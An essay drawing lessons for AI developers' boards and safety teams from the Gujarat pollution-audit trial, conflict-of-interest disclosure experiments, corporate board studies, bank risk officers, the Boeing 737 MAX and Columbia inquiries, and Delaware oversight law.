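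Since 1996, Gujarat had required heavily polluting factories to submit a yearly audit of their emissions to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports. These safeguards achieved little. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper one cost around 40,000 at a typical textile plant. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported. The regulator considered the reports so unreliable that it barely looked at them.

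The trial covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts.

The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant, and the plant had to accept that auditor. Under the old rules, an auditor with a reputation for leniency could expect more business, but random assignment removed that advantage.

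Auditors received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a common fund, whatever they reported. This was enough to cover proper measurements and leave a small margin. Plants could no longer withhold the fee or bargain it down below the cost of an honest audit.

**Back-checks.** Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, using the same methods at the same places. The auditors knew what share of readings the colleges would repeat, but not which ones. Half of these checks took place within about ten days of the audit. The colleges were not certified to audit plants of this type, so they did not compete with the auditors for business.

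In the second year only, auditors' fees depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. Duflo and colleagues could then compare reports with actual pollution in both groups. For fine dust from boiler chimneys, auditors working under the old rules reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit, but the colleges found that 59% exceeded it. The false readings clustered just below the limit, where a plant would pass without looking suspiciously clean.

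| Share of dust readings between 75% and 100% of the legal limit | Auditors' reports | Independent re-tests |
|---|---|---|
| **Plants under the old rules** | 73% | 19% |
| **Plants under the new rules** | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules reported a pass about 29 percentage points more often than the colleges did. The new rules cut that gap by 23 points, or roughly 80%. Around 30% of plants in each group filed no report in a given year, but the improvement was still 19 points after adjusting for the kinds of plants that were missing.

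Better auditors might have joined the new scheme, which would have made the rules look more effective than they were. Duflo and colleagues therefore looked at audit firms that worked in both groups at once (15 in the second year). These firms reported more honestly at plants under the new rules. They had the skill and equipment to report accurately everywhere, so the old arrangement appears to have corrupted them. Better training or more principled staff would not have addressed the main problem.

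About six months after the last audits, pollution was also lower at plants under the new rules, by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much readings typically vary). The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. They had good reason to fear an honest report, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit and had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of the plants in the year before the trial.

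### Which part of the reform did the work

Duflo and colleagues introduced the new rules as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each part contributed. They argue that each part depends on the others. If nobody checked the readings, a plant could undo the effect of higher pay by offering the auditor a side payment. Back-checks would do little if plants still chose their auditors, because lenient auditors would still win business. Random assignment would fail if the fee did not cover the cost of measuring. They also have some evidence, though not from a randomized comparison, that paying auditors for accuracy further improved reporting in the second year.

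Pay alone does not seem to explain the result. The researchers estimated that an auditor who had previously measured nothing would spend about 26,000 rupees more to do the job properly, while the average fee rose by only 21,000. Even in the second year, an honest auditor on the top rate kept about 26,500 after those costs, while one who invented the readings and fell into the lowest band kept 35,000. These are averages, and costs differed between plants, but they suggest that auditors also feared losing their certificates or their place in the scheme, which the back-checks made more likely. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors* cites a similar finding from Di Tella and Schargrodsky's (2003) study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, where higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high.

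If one reading in five is re-tested, and each false reading has the same independent chance of being picked, an auditor who invents ten has only an 11% chance of escaping every check (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11). The rate was public and fixed in advance, like the audit plan that the board commits to in the inspection game. Unlike the leader in that game, some auditors kept cheating, probably because getting caught did not reliably bring a large penalty.

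More checking does not always help. During the same period, the researchers tested more frequent government inspections at some of Gujarat's plants (*The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, 2018). The regulator became more than twice as likely to inspect these plants and to cite them for violations. But it was no more likely to find the extreme polluters or to impose costly penalties, and average emissions did not fall significantly. Inspectors had already been using their judgement to visit the worst plants, so the extra visits mostly went to plants with less to find. A board that doubled its safety reviews without choosing them well might also see little benefit.

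### Applying the Gujarat reforms to safety teams

Back-checks are probably the easiest part for an AI developer to copy. The board could have a second team rerun a random sample of the tests in each Capabilities Report, as long as that team does not answer to the executive who wants to release the model. This would catch false or careless results but not a badly chosen set of tests, because the reruns would leave out whatever the original tests left out. In Gujarat, everyone knew what to measure because the law listed the pollutants and set the limits, but no such list exists for a new model.

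The readings just below the legal limit suggest that OpenAI's board could also check whether test results tend to fall slightly short of the threshold for "High" capability. One near miss proves nothing, and a developer releases too few major models for a pattern to become as clear as it did with hundreds of readings. But a threshold that triggers expensive safeguards gives people a reason to stop just short of it, so directors should ask for the actual scores as well as whether the model reached the threshold.

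The rules on assignment and pay are harder to apply to AI developers. A developer may have only one team that knows how to test for a particular danger, and so be unable to assign testers at random. It can still stop the head of a product from choosing who evaluates that product. The central fund resembles the one Caputo proposed for safety teams. The auditors in Gujarat are more like outside auditors of AI models, whom developers often select and pay, than like safety staff.

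The auditors in Gujarat were also dishonest in a simple way, since many seem to have sold passing grades. Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore (2002), whom Duflo and colleagues discuss, suggested a subtler problem: auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests psychologically cannot stay impartial. The trial shows that better incentives can change auditors' reports substantially despite any such ties, but these auditors spent only about three days a year at each plant. A safety researcher may work beside the product team every day, own shares in the company and believe in its mission. A bonus for accuracy might do much less to correct a bias that the researcher does not notice.

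The honest reports in Gujarat went to a regulator that could close a plant, and owners knew this. The trial tested how to get truthful information to a regulator already willing to act on it. If a board would never delay a profitable release, truthful reports would not give executives a comparable reason to change their plans.

### When disclosure makes advice worse

Changing who pays an overseer is difficult, so companies often settle for disclosure. A director declares a financial stake in the decision, stays in the room and gives an opinion, and colleagues are supposed to allow for the possible bias. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this reasoning in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005).

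In one experiment, students estimated the value of jars of coins and earned more for accurate guesses. They saw each jar only briefly and from a distance, but received a suggestion from an adviser who had examined it more closely. Some advisers also earned more when the student's guess was accurate, while others had a conflict of interest because they earned more when the guess was high. The students knew about this conflict in one version of the experiment but not in another.

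Advisers with a conflict of interest suggested higher values than those without one, and suggested even higher values when the estimators knew about the conflict. Estimators discounted the advice after disclosure, but not enough to offset the added exaggeration. They guessed less accurately and earned less than estimators who had not been told about the conflict, while the advisers earned more.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a jar holds $20. An adviser with a secret conflict suggests $24, and the estimator takes off $2 and guesses $22. Once the conflict is disclosed, the adviser suggests $30, and the estimator takes off $5 and guesses $25. The estimator is more suspicious after disclosure, but the guess is $5 too high instead of $2.

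Cain and his co-authors offered two explanations for the advisers' behaviour. Some may exaggerate to offset the discount they expect listeners to apply. Others may feel that they no longer owe the listener an unbiased opinion once the listener has been warned. The estimators could not know how large a correction to make, and people find it difficult to ignore a number once somebody has suggested it.

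Unlike these students, directors can question a colleague, ask for the evidence and consult somebody else. A director with a reputation to protect may also exaggerate less than an anonymous adviser. But if a director discloses that they own shares in an AI developer and then says that a model is safe enough to release, the others must still guess how much the shares have affected that opinion, with no standard discount to apply. They may also find it awkward to ignore a colleague who has just been candid. Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found in *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013) that people trusted advice less after the adviser disclosed a conflict but felt more pressure to follow it, partly because refusing seemed to accuse the adviser of bias. The pressure eased when a third party disclosed the conflict or when people could decide in private.

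A company secretary could therefore announce directors' interests, and if a director with a conflict recused themselves, the others would not have to guess how much to discount that director's advice. Recusal has a drawback at an AI developer, because the person with the conflict may also understand the model best. The board could still ask that person for facts and test results, which others can check, without asking for a recommendation.

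Disclosure works better when advisers can avoid having a conflict. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to accept an arrangement that would bias them. Advisers who would have to disclose the arrangement were more likely to reject it, apparently so that they could say they had no conflict, and their advice was better as a result. A disclosure rule is therefore likely to do more good before a director buys shares or takes a second job than after. It can do little about conflicts that already exist, such as those of a founder or a safety researcher paid partly in stock.

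## Statistical studies of boards and risk officers in other firms

Researchers cannot assign directors to companies at random, as the researchers in Gujarat did with auditors and factories. Economists instead compare thousands of companies that chose their own directors, which makes it hard to tell cause from effect. For example, a struggling company may appoint more independent directors, who then appear to have caused the struggle. Some economists get around this by studying a legal change that forced certain companies to alter their boards but not others. Economists in this field judge boards by profits, share prices, executive pay or bank losses, not by harm to the public. A board that delayed a dangerous but profitable product would therefore look like a failure on most of these measures.

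### Outside directors and the cost of information

Outside directors do not work for the company and usually know less about it than its executives do. Those who count as independent also have no business or family ties to it. For years researchers found no reliable link between the share of outsiders on a board and the company's performance. In *When are outside directors effective?*, Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010) found that adding outsiders improved performance where information about the company was easy to get and worsened it where information was hard to get, which likely explains the earlier results.

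Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas used the reforms that followed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 US law on corporate governance. The act required audit committees to consist entirely of independent directors, and the main stock exchanges then required independent majorities on whole boards. These rules applied regardless of a company's profits, so the changes they forced were probably not a response to good or bad results. An earlier draft of the paper, from 2007, covers 2,897 companies between 1996 and 2005, of which 36% did not meet the act's requirements in 2000. To estimate how hard a company was for outsiders to understand, the economists looked at how many stock analysts forecast its earnings, how wrong the forecasts were and how much the analysts disagreed.

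In the draft, a one-standard-deviation increase in the share of outsiders on the board had no clear effect on average. Where information about the company was hard to get, the increase lowered the return on assets by 2.2 percentage points and the company's market value relative to its assets by about 18%. Where information was easy to get, it raised the return on assets by 1.6 percentage points and relative market value by 11%.

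Duchin and colleagues use a simple model to explain how one rule can help some companies and hurt others. In the model, Δ is a company's value under a board that outsiders control, minus its value under insiders. Δ falls as information becomes harder to obtain. A chief executive who gains a private benefit α from an insider board will accept outsider control only if Δ is greater than α. If α is 5 and Δ is 3, the chief executive keeps the insiders, and a rule that imposes outsiders raises the company's value by 3. At a company where Δ is −4, insiders were the right choice, and the same rule lowers the company's value by 4. Both companies had insider boards before the rule, so nobody could have told from board membership which one it would help.

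The main reason to doubt that the new outside directors caused the result is that the 2002 reforms changed much more than the number of outsiders. For instance, chief executives had to certify their accounts, and the press watched companies more closely. If these changes affected companies with insider boards more than others, the result could be due to them rather than to the new directors. Another limitation is that analysts' forecasts measure what investors know about earnings, which may differ from what directors know.

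Information costs may also change. *The Effect of Board Independence on Information Asymmetry* (2016) presents evidence that independent boards narrow the gaps in what investors know, because their companies disclose more and attract more analysts. An opaque company might therefore do badly with new outside directors at first and better once they have made it more open. As Armstrong, Core and Guay (2013) point out in *Do Independent Directors Cause Improvements in Firm Transparency?*, some researchers instead treat a company's transparency as given and study what kind of board suits it.

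Outside directors of an AI developer probably have difficulty getting the information they need. They have to understand tests for dangerous abilities as well as earnings, and few outsiders can judge those tests without help. Duchin and colleagues measured only losses to the company, so their results do not show that the board should consist of insiders. The results better support making this information easier for outside directors to obtain and understand.

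### Boards that spend most of their effort on monitoring

The 2002 reforms also gave independent directors more committee work. According to MIT Sloan Management Review, the share of independent directors who served on more than one committee rose from 48% in 2000 to 61% in 2011.

In *The costs of intense board monitoring*, Faleye, Hoitash and Hoitash (2011) asked whether heavy monitoring duties made boards worse at giving advice. They classed a board as an intense monitor if most of its independent directors sat on at least two of the three main monitoring committees, which handle audit, pay and nominations. These boards monitored better. They were more likely to replace a chief executive whose company performed badly, they gave executives less pay beyond what the job would explain, and their companies manipulated earnings less. But they gave weaker strategic advice, and their managers focused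 more on short-term results. Based on the companies' market value, Faleye and colleagues concluded that the losses outweighed the gains, especially at complex companies and those that depended on acquisitions or innovation.

Companies choose who sits on which committee, so the result is hard to interpret. A board that already distrusts the chief executive may put its most independent members on several committees, and the poor performance that follows may come from whatever caused the distrust. Small boards also have to put the same people on several committees.

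Even if intense monitoring does weaken advice, the committee lists do not show why. Directors may run out of time, or the chief executive may tell them less, as in Adams and Ferreira's model of friendly boards. The remedy depends on which explanation is right. Adding directors could solve a shortage of time, but more directors with the same powers would not make a guarded chief executive more candid.

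AI developers are complex and depend on innovation, so they resemble the companies where Faleye and colleagues found that close board monitoring did the most harm. A board whose main concern was safety might accept slower innovation to avoid a disaster. Short-term thinking is more worrying, because a chief executive who fears dismissal after a bad quarter may cut safety research first, since it takes years to produce results. The boards in the study monitored pay, accounts and returns, and a developer's board could examine all three closely and still know very little about the company's models.

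### Directors appointed under the current chief executive

Even an independent director may owe their seat to the chief executive. Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014), in *Co-opted Boards*, call directors "co-opted" if they joined the board after the current chief executive took office. In their sample of companies from 1996 to 2010, drawn from the S&P 1500, a broad index of large and smaller American companies, an average of 69% of directors were independent, but 47% were co-opted.

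On a hypothetical board of ten, six directors are co-opted, meaning they joined under the current chief executive. Five of those six are independent, as are three of the other four. The board is therefore 80% independent by the usual measure, but only 30% of its members are both independent and not co-opted. Coles and colleagues found that the directors in this last group were the ones who made a difference to monitoring. Co-opted directors monitored weakly even when they were independent.

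The clearest effect was on dismissals. Boards are normally more likely to dismiss a chief executive after poor share returns. This link was almost two-thirds weaker when the co-opted share of the board was one standard deviation above average (79% instead of 47%), and it nearly disappeared when the whole board was co-opted. A one-standard-deviation increase in co-option was also associated with about 7% higher pay for the chief executive, or roughly $345,000 a year, and 3% higher investment in plant and equipment.

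Co-option rises with a chief executive's tenure, and long-serving chief executives may be powerful for other reasons. Coles and colleagues therefore adjusted for tenure, and separately for new directors' inexperience, and the results held. They also compared each company with itself over time, which rules out explanations based on permanent differences between companies.

They then used the 2002 exchange rules as a natural experiment. Companies that lacked an independent majority mostly complied by adding new independent directors. All these directors joined after the sitting chief executive, so a reform meant to strengthen boards also made them more co-opted. The experiment supports only some of the original findings.

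| As the co-opted share of the board rises | Main analysis | Estimates using the 2002 rules |
|---|---|---|
| **Dismissal depends less on share returns** | Clear effect | Same direction, less certain |
| **The chief executive is paid more** | Clear effect | Clear effect |
| **The chief executive's wealth depends less on the share price** | Weak evidence | No clear effect |
| **The company invests more** | Clear effect | Same direction, but could be chance |

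To get these estimates, Coles and colleagues had to assume that the other reforms of 2002 changed dismissals, pay and investment in the same way at both groups of companies. Their data on dismissals are also rough. Companies often describe a dismissal as a voluntary departure, so the researchers counted every chief executive who left before age 60 as dismissed. That count includes some who left by choice and misses older ones whom the board forced out.

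Researchers disagree about whether co-option is harmful. *Two Decades of Board Co-Option Research*, a review of the field, describes one group of studies in which co-opted boards protect executives at shareholders' expense and another in which the same protection encourages innovation. *The bright side of co‐opted boards*, one of the favourable studies, presents evidence that companies with more co-opted independent directors innovate more, apparently because their managers worry less about losing their jobs if a risky project fails. By contrast, Miah and Hasan (2025) report in *How Co-Opted Boards Lead to Anti-Takeover Provisions* that co-opted boards adopt more defences against hostile takeovers, which removes a threat that might otherwise discipline managers.

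The two groups mostly agree that co-opted boards protect the chief executive, but disagree about whether this protection does more good than harm. An AI developer's chief executive who wanted to delay a model for safety reasons would need protection from impatient investors, and a defence against takeovers might help. But the same loyal directors could also help a chief executive release a model over the safety team's objections. Coles and colleagues measured reactions to poor share returns, so their results don't show whether co-opted directors would also overlook a safety failure. That seems likely, because a director who finds it hard to confront the chief executive over money will probably find it hard to do so over a disputed test result.

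### Risk officers in banks

Safety teams resemble the risk departments of banks, which have to restrain colleagues who earn bonuses by taking risks. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, collected information from the annual filings of 72 American bank holding companies, which together held 78% of the banking system's assets in 2007. They scored each bank's risk management every year from 1994 to 2009 on six points:

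- whether the bank had a chief risk officer with responsibility for risk across the whole company
- whether this person was an executive officer
- whether this person was among the five highest-paid executives
- the risk officer's pay, without stock and options, as a share of the chief executive's total pay
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had experience in banking or finance
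- whether that committee met more often during the year than the average bank's did.

Ellul and Yerramilli combined the six items into one index with principal component analysis, which weights each item by how strongly it varies with the others, so they did not have to decide which items mattered most. Some of the pay figures are estimates, because companies have to disclose the pay of only their top five executives. If the risk officer was not among them, the economists assumed pay just below that of the fifth.

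The researchers measured the risk of large losses by the average fall in a bank's share price on its worst 5% of trading days each year, which was 4.7% across the sample. From 1995 to 2010, a one-standard-deviation rise in the index was associated with a 5.4% to 13.2% reduction in this measure the following year, depending on the statistical method. For an average bank, this would be a modest improvement, from a 4.7% loss on its worst days to between 4.1% and 4.4%.

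Banks that scored higher on the index before the financial crisis also had fewer bad loans, higher profits and better share returns in 2007 and 2008. The evidence that they held fewer risky mortgage securities and traded fewer derivatives is weaker. Ellul and Yerramilli (2010) reported both differences in a draft, but by 2012 they had found that neither was statistically significant once they allowed for the unusually large holdings of the biggest banks.

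A cautious bank may both take fewer risks and hire a powerful risk officer, in which case the officer would be a sign of caution and not its cause. The economists' findings partly support this explanation. Banks that suffered most in the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had weaker risk management in the following decade and did not strengthen it more than other banks did, which suggests that a bank's attitude to risk is hard to change even after a crisis.

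Ellul and Yerramilli tried to rule out this explanation by comparing each bank with itself over time. They also predicted a bank's risk management index from how much other banks of similar size had strengthened theirs after 1998, since a bank's own attitude to risk should not affect what its peers do. Strong risk management was still associated with smaller losses. They accept that changes in attitude to risk probably explain part of this result, but conclude that such changes cannot explain all of it.

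The economists also tested whether the risk officer or the board committee mattered more. In the crisis, smaller losses and fewer bad loans were associated mainly with an experienced and active committee, while higher profits were associated mainly with a well-paid risk officer. Over the longer period, neither had a clear effect on its own when they compared each bank with itself over time. Merely having a risk officer cannot have been enough, because every bank in the sample had one by 2008.

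Banks with a high risk management index had better share returns during the crisis but not at other times. The value of a safety team at an AI developer may likewise be invisible until something goes wrong, although the team costs money every year. A board that judged the team by recent results would tend to cut it during a long period without accidents.

### Reporting lines, expertise and tenure

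The index covers the risk officer's rank and pay but not whether the officer reports to the board or to the chief executive. A developer whose head of safety reported directly to the board but was junior and badly paid could not count on the benefits that Ellul and Yerramilli found. Duchin and colleagues' results indirectly support direct reporting, because it would make it easier for outside directors to get information. Direct reporting would probably work best if the head of safety also had high rank and a committee met often enough to hear their reports.

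The case for expertise on the board is stronger, though still indirect. In 69% of the yearly observations, the bank's risk committee had no independent member with experience in finance. Banks whose committees had such a member and met often tended to do better in the crisis. But banks with more financial experts among their independent directors had weaker risk departments, perhaps because they treated the experts as a substitute for the department. An AI developer that appoints a machine-learning researcher to its board might similarly be tempted to spend less on its safety team, which would be unwise because a part-time director cannot run the team's tests.

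Coles and colleagues' findings suggest that a board should keep some directors who joined before the chief executive, or at least some whom the chief executive did not help choose. Their measure counts any director who joined after the chief executive took office as co-opted. It therefore works badly for companies still run by their founders, where almost every director would count as co-opted regardless of who chose them. Directors elected by Anthropic's trustees would also count as co-opted if they joined during the current chief executive's tenure, although the trustees exist to choose directors independently. For an AI developer, it is more useful to ask who nominated each director and who can refuse to reappoint them.

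All of this advice comes from studies of outcomes common enough to count. Coles and colleagues analysed about 470 departures, and every bank has bad trading days every year. No comparable sample of AI disasters exists, and a model could do great harm to outsiders before affecting the developer's profits or share price. Even the bank study, which comes closest to measuring the risk of a catastrophe, counts only shareholders' losses and leaves out the harm to people who lost their homes or jobs in the crisis.

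## Accident inquiries and court cases on board oversight of safety

Disasters are too rare for most statistical studies, but investigators can use emails, minutes and interviews to reconstruct how one happened. The crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners in 2018 and 2019 and the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003 are useful cases for AI developers because Boeing and NASA both built machines that few outsiders understood, worked to tight schedules and relied on their own employees to say when something was unsafe.

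### What Boeing's directors heard and asked

Much of the public evidence about Boeing's board comes from a lawsuit by its stockholders. The judge, Zurn (2021), decided only whether the suit, *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, could go ahead, so she had to accept the stockholders' specific allegations as true. The directors later settled, and no trial tested the allegations. But the allegations draw on more than 44,100 documents that the stockholders obtained from Boeing, including board minutes and executives' emails.

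Boeing had fitted larger engines to an old design, which made the plane's nose tilt up too far. To correct this, Boeing added software called MCAS that automatically pushed the nose down. In the final version, one faulty sensor could activate it. At the 2011 board meeting that approved the plane, the directors asked about schedules, staffing and contract penalties. Three people who attended said no director asked whether the larger engines were safe.

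On 29 October 2018 a 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed, killing all 189 people on board. A second, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed on 10 March 2019 and killed 157.

| Date | What management told the directors | What the directors did |
|---|---|---|
| **5 November 2018** | The fleet is safe (no mention of MCAS) | Asked for nothing more, as far as the documents show |
| **13 November** | A press report that Boeing had withheld information about the software is false | Accepted this, although one director had forwarded a news summary and expected a briefing |
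| **23 November** | Talking points for a call explained MCAS and a planned software change, and defended the plane | Held the call, which was optional and left no minutes |
| **16–17 December** | A legal memo covered the crash among other matters | Allotted five minutes to the memo |
| **25 February 2019** | The general counsel gave a legal update | Put off any investigation of their own, probably until regulators had finished |
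| **12 March** | Other countries are grounding the plane under political pressure, without new facts | One director praised the chief executive's leadership |

After the first crash, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, estimated that the unchanged software would cause a fatal crash every two to three years. Boeing's own analysis matched this estimate, but management did not brief the board on the risk.

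None of the five committees on Boeing's board was responsible for aircraft safety. The audit committee dealt with risk in general but concentrated on finances and production. The company's main internal body for safety concerns ranked below the most senior executives and had no way to report to the board. In the summer of 2018, a manager at the 737 factory wrote that he was hesitant to put his family on a Boeing plane. Some such warnings reached senior management, but none reached the directors.

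Boeing's experience casts doubt on the prediction in Adams and Ferreira's model that a chief executive will confide in a friendly board to get its advice. Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, seems to have treated the first crash mainly as a public relations problem, and a chief executive who doesn't want advice on safety has little reason to share bad news about it.

Muilenburg may not have known enough either. He later acknowledged that better information would have supported grounding the fleet soon after the first crash, and he did not begin to get detailed weekly reports of the safety issues engineers were discussing until late 2019. So if the board had asked him tougher questions, he might have given sincere but wrong answers. The directors also needed to hear from people several levels below him.

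The board set up a temporary committee on aircraft safety in April 2019 and a permanent one that August. At more than half of the temporary committee's 18 fact-finding sessions, only one director turned up.

### Employees who certify aircraft for the regulator

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, blamed the crashes on engineers' faulty assumptions, management's lack of openness and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) listed production pressure and "conflicted representation" among the main factors. Republicans on the committee called the report "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*.

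The conflict of interest arises because the FAA delegates part of its work to the manufacturer. More than 1,000 Boeing employees approve designs, witness tests and inspect parts on the FAA's behalf, while Boeing pays them and controls their careers. They are less independent than the auditors in Gujarat, whom factories had to hire from outside.

Congress ordered an expert review of this system after the crashes. The panel interviewed more than 250 people and published its findings in February 2024, in the FAA's *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report*. Boeing had by then moved the certifying employees into a separate reporting line, which the panel thought had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation. But it found several ways in which pressure could continue:

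- Managers could still retaliate through salaries and through the rankings that decide whom the company furloughs. Some employees reported unrequested changes of assignment after they had raised concerns.
- Some engineers had new supervisors on paper but went on reporting to the old ones.
- The supervisor who controlled an engineer's pay also took part in the yearly audit of that engineer's certification work.
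- A manager who decided on pay and promotion might have to investigate a safety report from their own reporting chain.
- FAA staff described cases in which their own managers had agreed with Boeing to overrule them and the certifying employees, without consulting either.

Employees also doubted that Boeing's anonymous reporting system hid their identities, and preferred to take concerns to their managers. That may work well with a good manager, but the panel could not confirm that anyone systematically recorded and resolved those concerns. The panel also asked Boeing for measurements of whether its protections for employees who do certification work were effective, and Boeing supplied none.

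The board had a safety committee throughout the review period and had linked executives' pay to safety, but product safety accounted for only about 4% of the annual bonus for 2022. The FAA announced in *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024) that it agreed with all 53 of the panel's recommendations.

Safety researchers at AI developers are in a similar position when they decide whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. Moving them to another department would help only if the executive who wants to release the model also lost influence over their pay, promotion and assignments.

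### Columbia and the independent engineering authority

Columbia broke up while returning to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had struck the left wing during launch. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers did not pursue the requests. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found in its August 2003 report that engineers had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when managers should have had to prove it was safe.

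The investigators found that the shuttle had lost foam on more than 80% of the 79 missions for which they had pictures. Because shuttles had survived these losses on earlier flights, managers came to see foam as a routine maintenance problem rather than a danger.

The investigators traced this partly to how NASA divided responsibility. Shuttle programme managers had to keep to a budget and a launch schedule, and they could also waive technical requirements. Safety staff depended on the same programme for money and could not carry out detailed analyses of their own. Even a manager who is not reckless might accept another waiver in that position, to avoid a certain delay when an accident is only possible.

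The investigators therefore wanted a separate engineering authority that would set the technical requirements and have sole power to waive them. It would decide which events counted as anomalies and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. Under this plan the engineers could have blocked a launch, since a shuttle that failed a requirement could not fly without their waiver.

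NASA partly followed the plan. In 2003 it set up an Engineering and Safety Center that could run its own tests. It then gave technical authority to its chief engineer, who delegated it to specialists. In 2006 it moved much of this authority to engineering managers at its field centres, outside the shuttle programme.

The arrangement was soon tested in the summer of 2006, when the chief engineer and the head of safety both recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery because foam might again break off. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. They did not take the matter further, because the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery returned safely, but that doesn't prove Griffin was right, just as earlier safe landings had not proved that foam was harmless. However, he had heard the objection from the people responsible for raising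 it, and the crew had a fallback. An AI developer could copy both conditions by requiring its head of safety to state a recommendation on the record and, before releasing a model, preparing a way to withdraw it.

### Hindsight and the firms without accidents

Inquiries start with a disaster and work backwards, so investigators notice the warnings that came true and rarely count similar warnings that weren't followed by an accident. The factory manager's letter is alarming because two planes crashed, but nobody has counted the similar letters that managers at other manufacturers received before their planes flew safely for years.

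The choice of cases misleads in the same way. If 80% of manufacturers had no safety committee and committees made no difference, about 80% of the manufacturers with serious accidents would also have none. Boeing's stockholders pointed to six airlines whose boards had safety committees or similar controls, but airlines operate aircraft rather than design them, and the stockholders chose the examples to support their case. The cases that reach court are also a selected group. Weinstein, Epstein and colleagues (2021), in *Boeing*, describe the ruling as one of several that followed a "corporate trauma" over product safety.

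The inquiries are still good evidence of how bad news fails to reach the people who need it, since emails and minutes can show who knew what and when. But a board cannot use them to estimate how much a safety committee or an independent engineering authority would reduce the chance of a disaster.

### The duty of oversight in Delaware law

Directors who fail to watch over a company can in principle owe it damages. This duty of oversight dates from *Caremark* (1996), a Delaware case about a healthcare company that faced charges over payments to doctors. A stockholder can show a breach in either of two ways:

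- The directors made no good-faith effort to set up a system that would report serious risks to them.
- They had such a system but knowingly ignored the warnings, or "red flags", that reached them.

Either way, the stockholder must show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were failing in their duty and were not just careless. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court treated the duty of oversight as part of the duty of loyalty. The D&O Diary's *AI Governance Is a Fiduciary Duty* (2026) points out that the company's charter therefore cannot shield directors from these claims.

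Most of these claims fail before trial. The judge in *Caremark* called his own doctrine "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff. A disaster does not prove that the directors acted in bad faith, and a board that tried to set up a reporting system has usually done enough to avoid liability, even if the system was poor.

Stockholders also face a procedural barrier. Because the company suffered the loss, the claim belongs to it, and its board normally decides whether to sue. To take over the claim, stockholders must show that the board cannot judge the matter fairly, for example because a majority of directors would probably be liable themselves. Boeing's stockholders argued this about nine of its twelve directors.

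The stockholders also have to plead specific facts before they can use the court's ordinary powers to obtain evidence, so they get these facts by using their right to inspect the company's records. Zurn thought it reasonable to infer that evidence in the directors' favour did not exist if it was missing from Boeing's documents. Lawyers therefore tell boards to document their safety work, as in *Weil Gotshal Discusses Boeing Decision and Board Oversight of Product Safety Risks* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021). Keeping good minutes can make directors more attentive, but a board could also produce many records without learning much.

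### Mission-critical risk

*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made the first kind of claim somewhat easier to bring. Ice cream contaminated with listeria had killed three customers, and the company's board had left food safety to management. The Delaware Supreme Court held that directors must oversee "mission critical" risks more rigorously. These are risks so central to the business that the board itself needs a way to hear about them, such as food safety risks at an ice cream maker.

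According to the complaint, the board had no committee on food safety, no regular time for discussing it and no rule requiring management to report on it. It also said that managers gave the board favorable news but withheld alarming reports. The company had followed some food regulations, but the court did not accept this as a substitute for board oversight.

Zurn found the allegations against Boeing "remarkably similar". She let both kinds of claim against the directors proceed, reasoning that they had no system for overseeing aircraft safety and that, even if they had one, they ignored the first crash.

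Zurn also found direct evidence of bad faith. Five days after the second crash, the director Arthur Collins proposed spending a whole board meeting on quality. He later reminded a colleague, David Calhoun, that another company's board on which both had served used to begin every meeting with product safety. Calhoun went on to tell newspapers that Boeing's board had met very quickly after the first crash and had considered grounding the plane. Zurn treated both statements as knowingly false.

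Collins's experience at the other company suggests that he knew what proper oversight looked like. His proposal is weaker evidence, because it shows what he thought after two crashes, not before the first. Using it against the board could also make directors elsewhere more reluctant to put sensible worries in writing.

Boeing's directors settled for $237.5 million, according to JD Supra's *Boeing's Board Agrees to $237.5 Million*.

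In January 2023 a Delaware court held that officers owe a duty of oversight too, in a case about McDonald's head of human resources and allegations of sexual misconduct. Officers must make a good-faith effort to stay informed about their own area and must report red flags upwards. A head of safety at an AI developer could therefore have a legal duty to tell the board about a serious danger. Stockholders who wanted to enforce that duty would still have to show that the board was unable to decide whether to sue. Zurn dismissed the claims against Boeing's officers because the stockholders had not shown this.

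### How lawyers apply the duty to AI developers

Much of the legal advice on board oversight of AI is for companies that use it. For example, Morrison Foerster's *Red Flags Everywhere!* tells directors to understand how their organisation and its competitors use AI. An AI developer's directors face a different problem, because the product itself may be dangerous.

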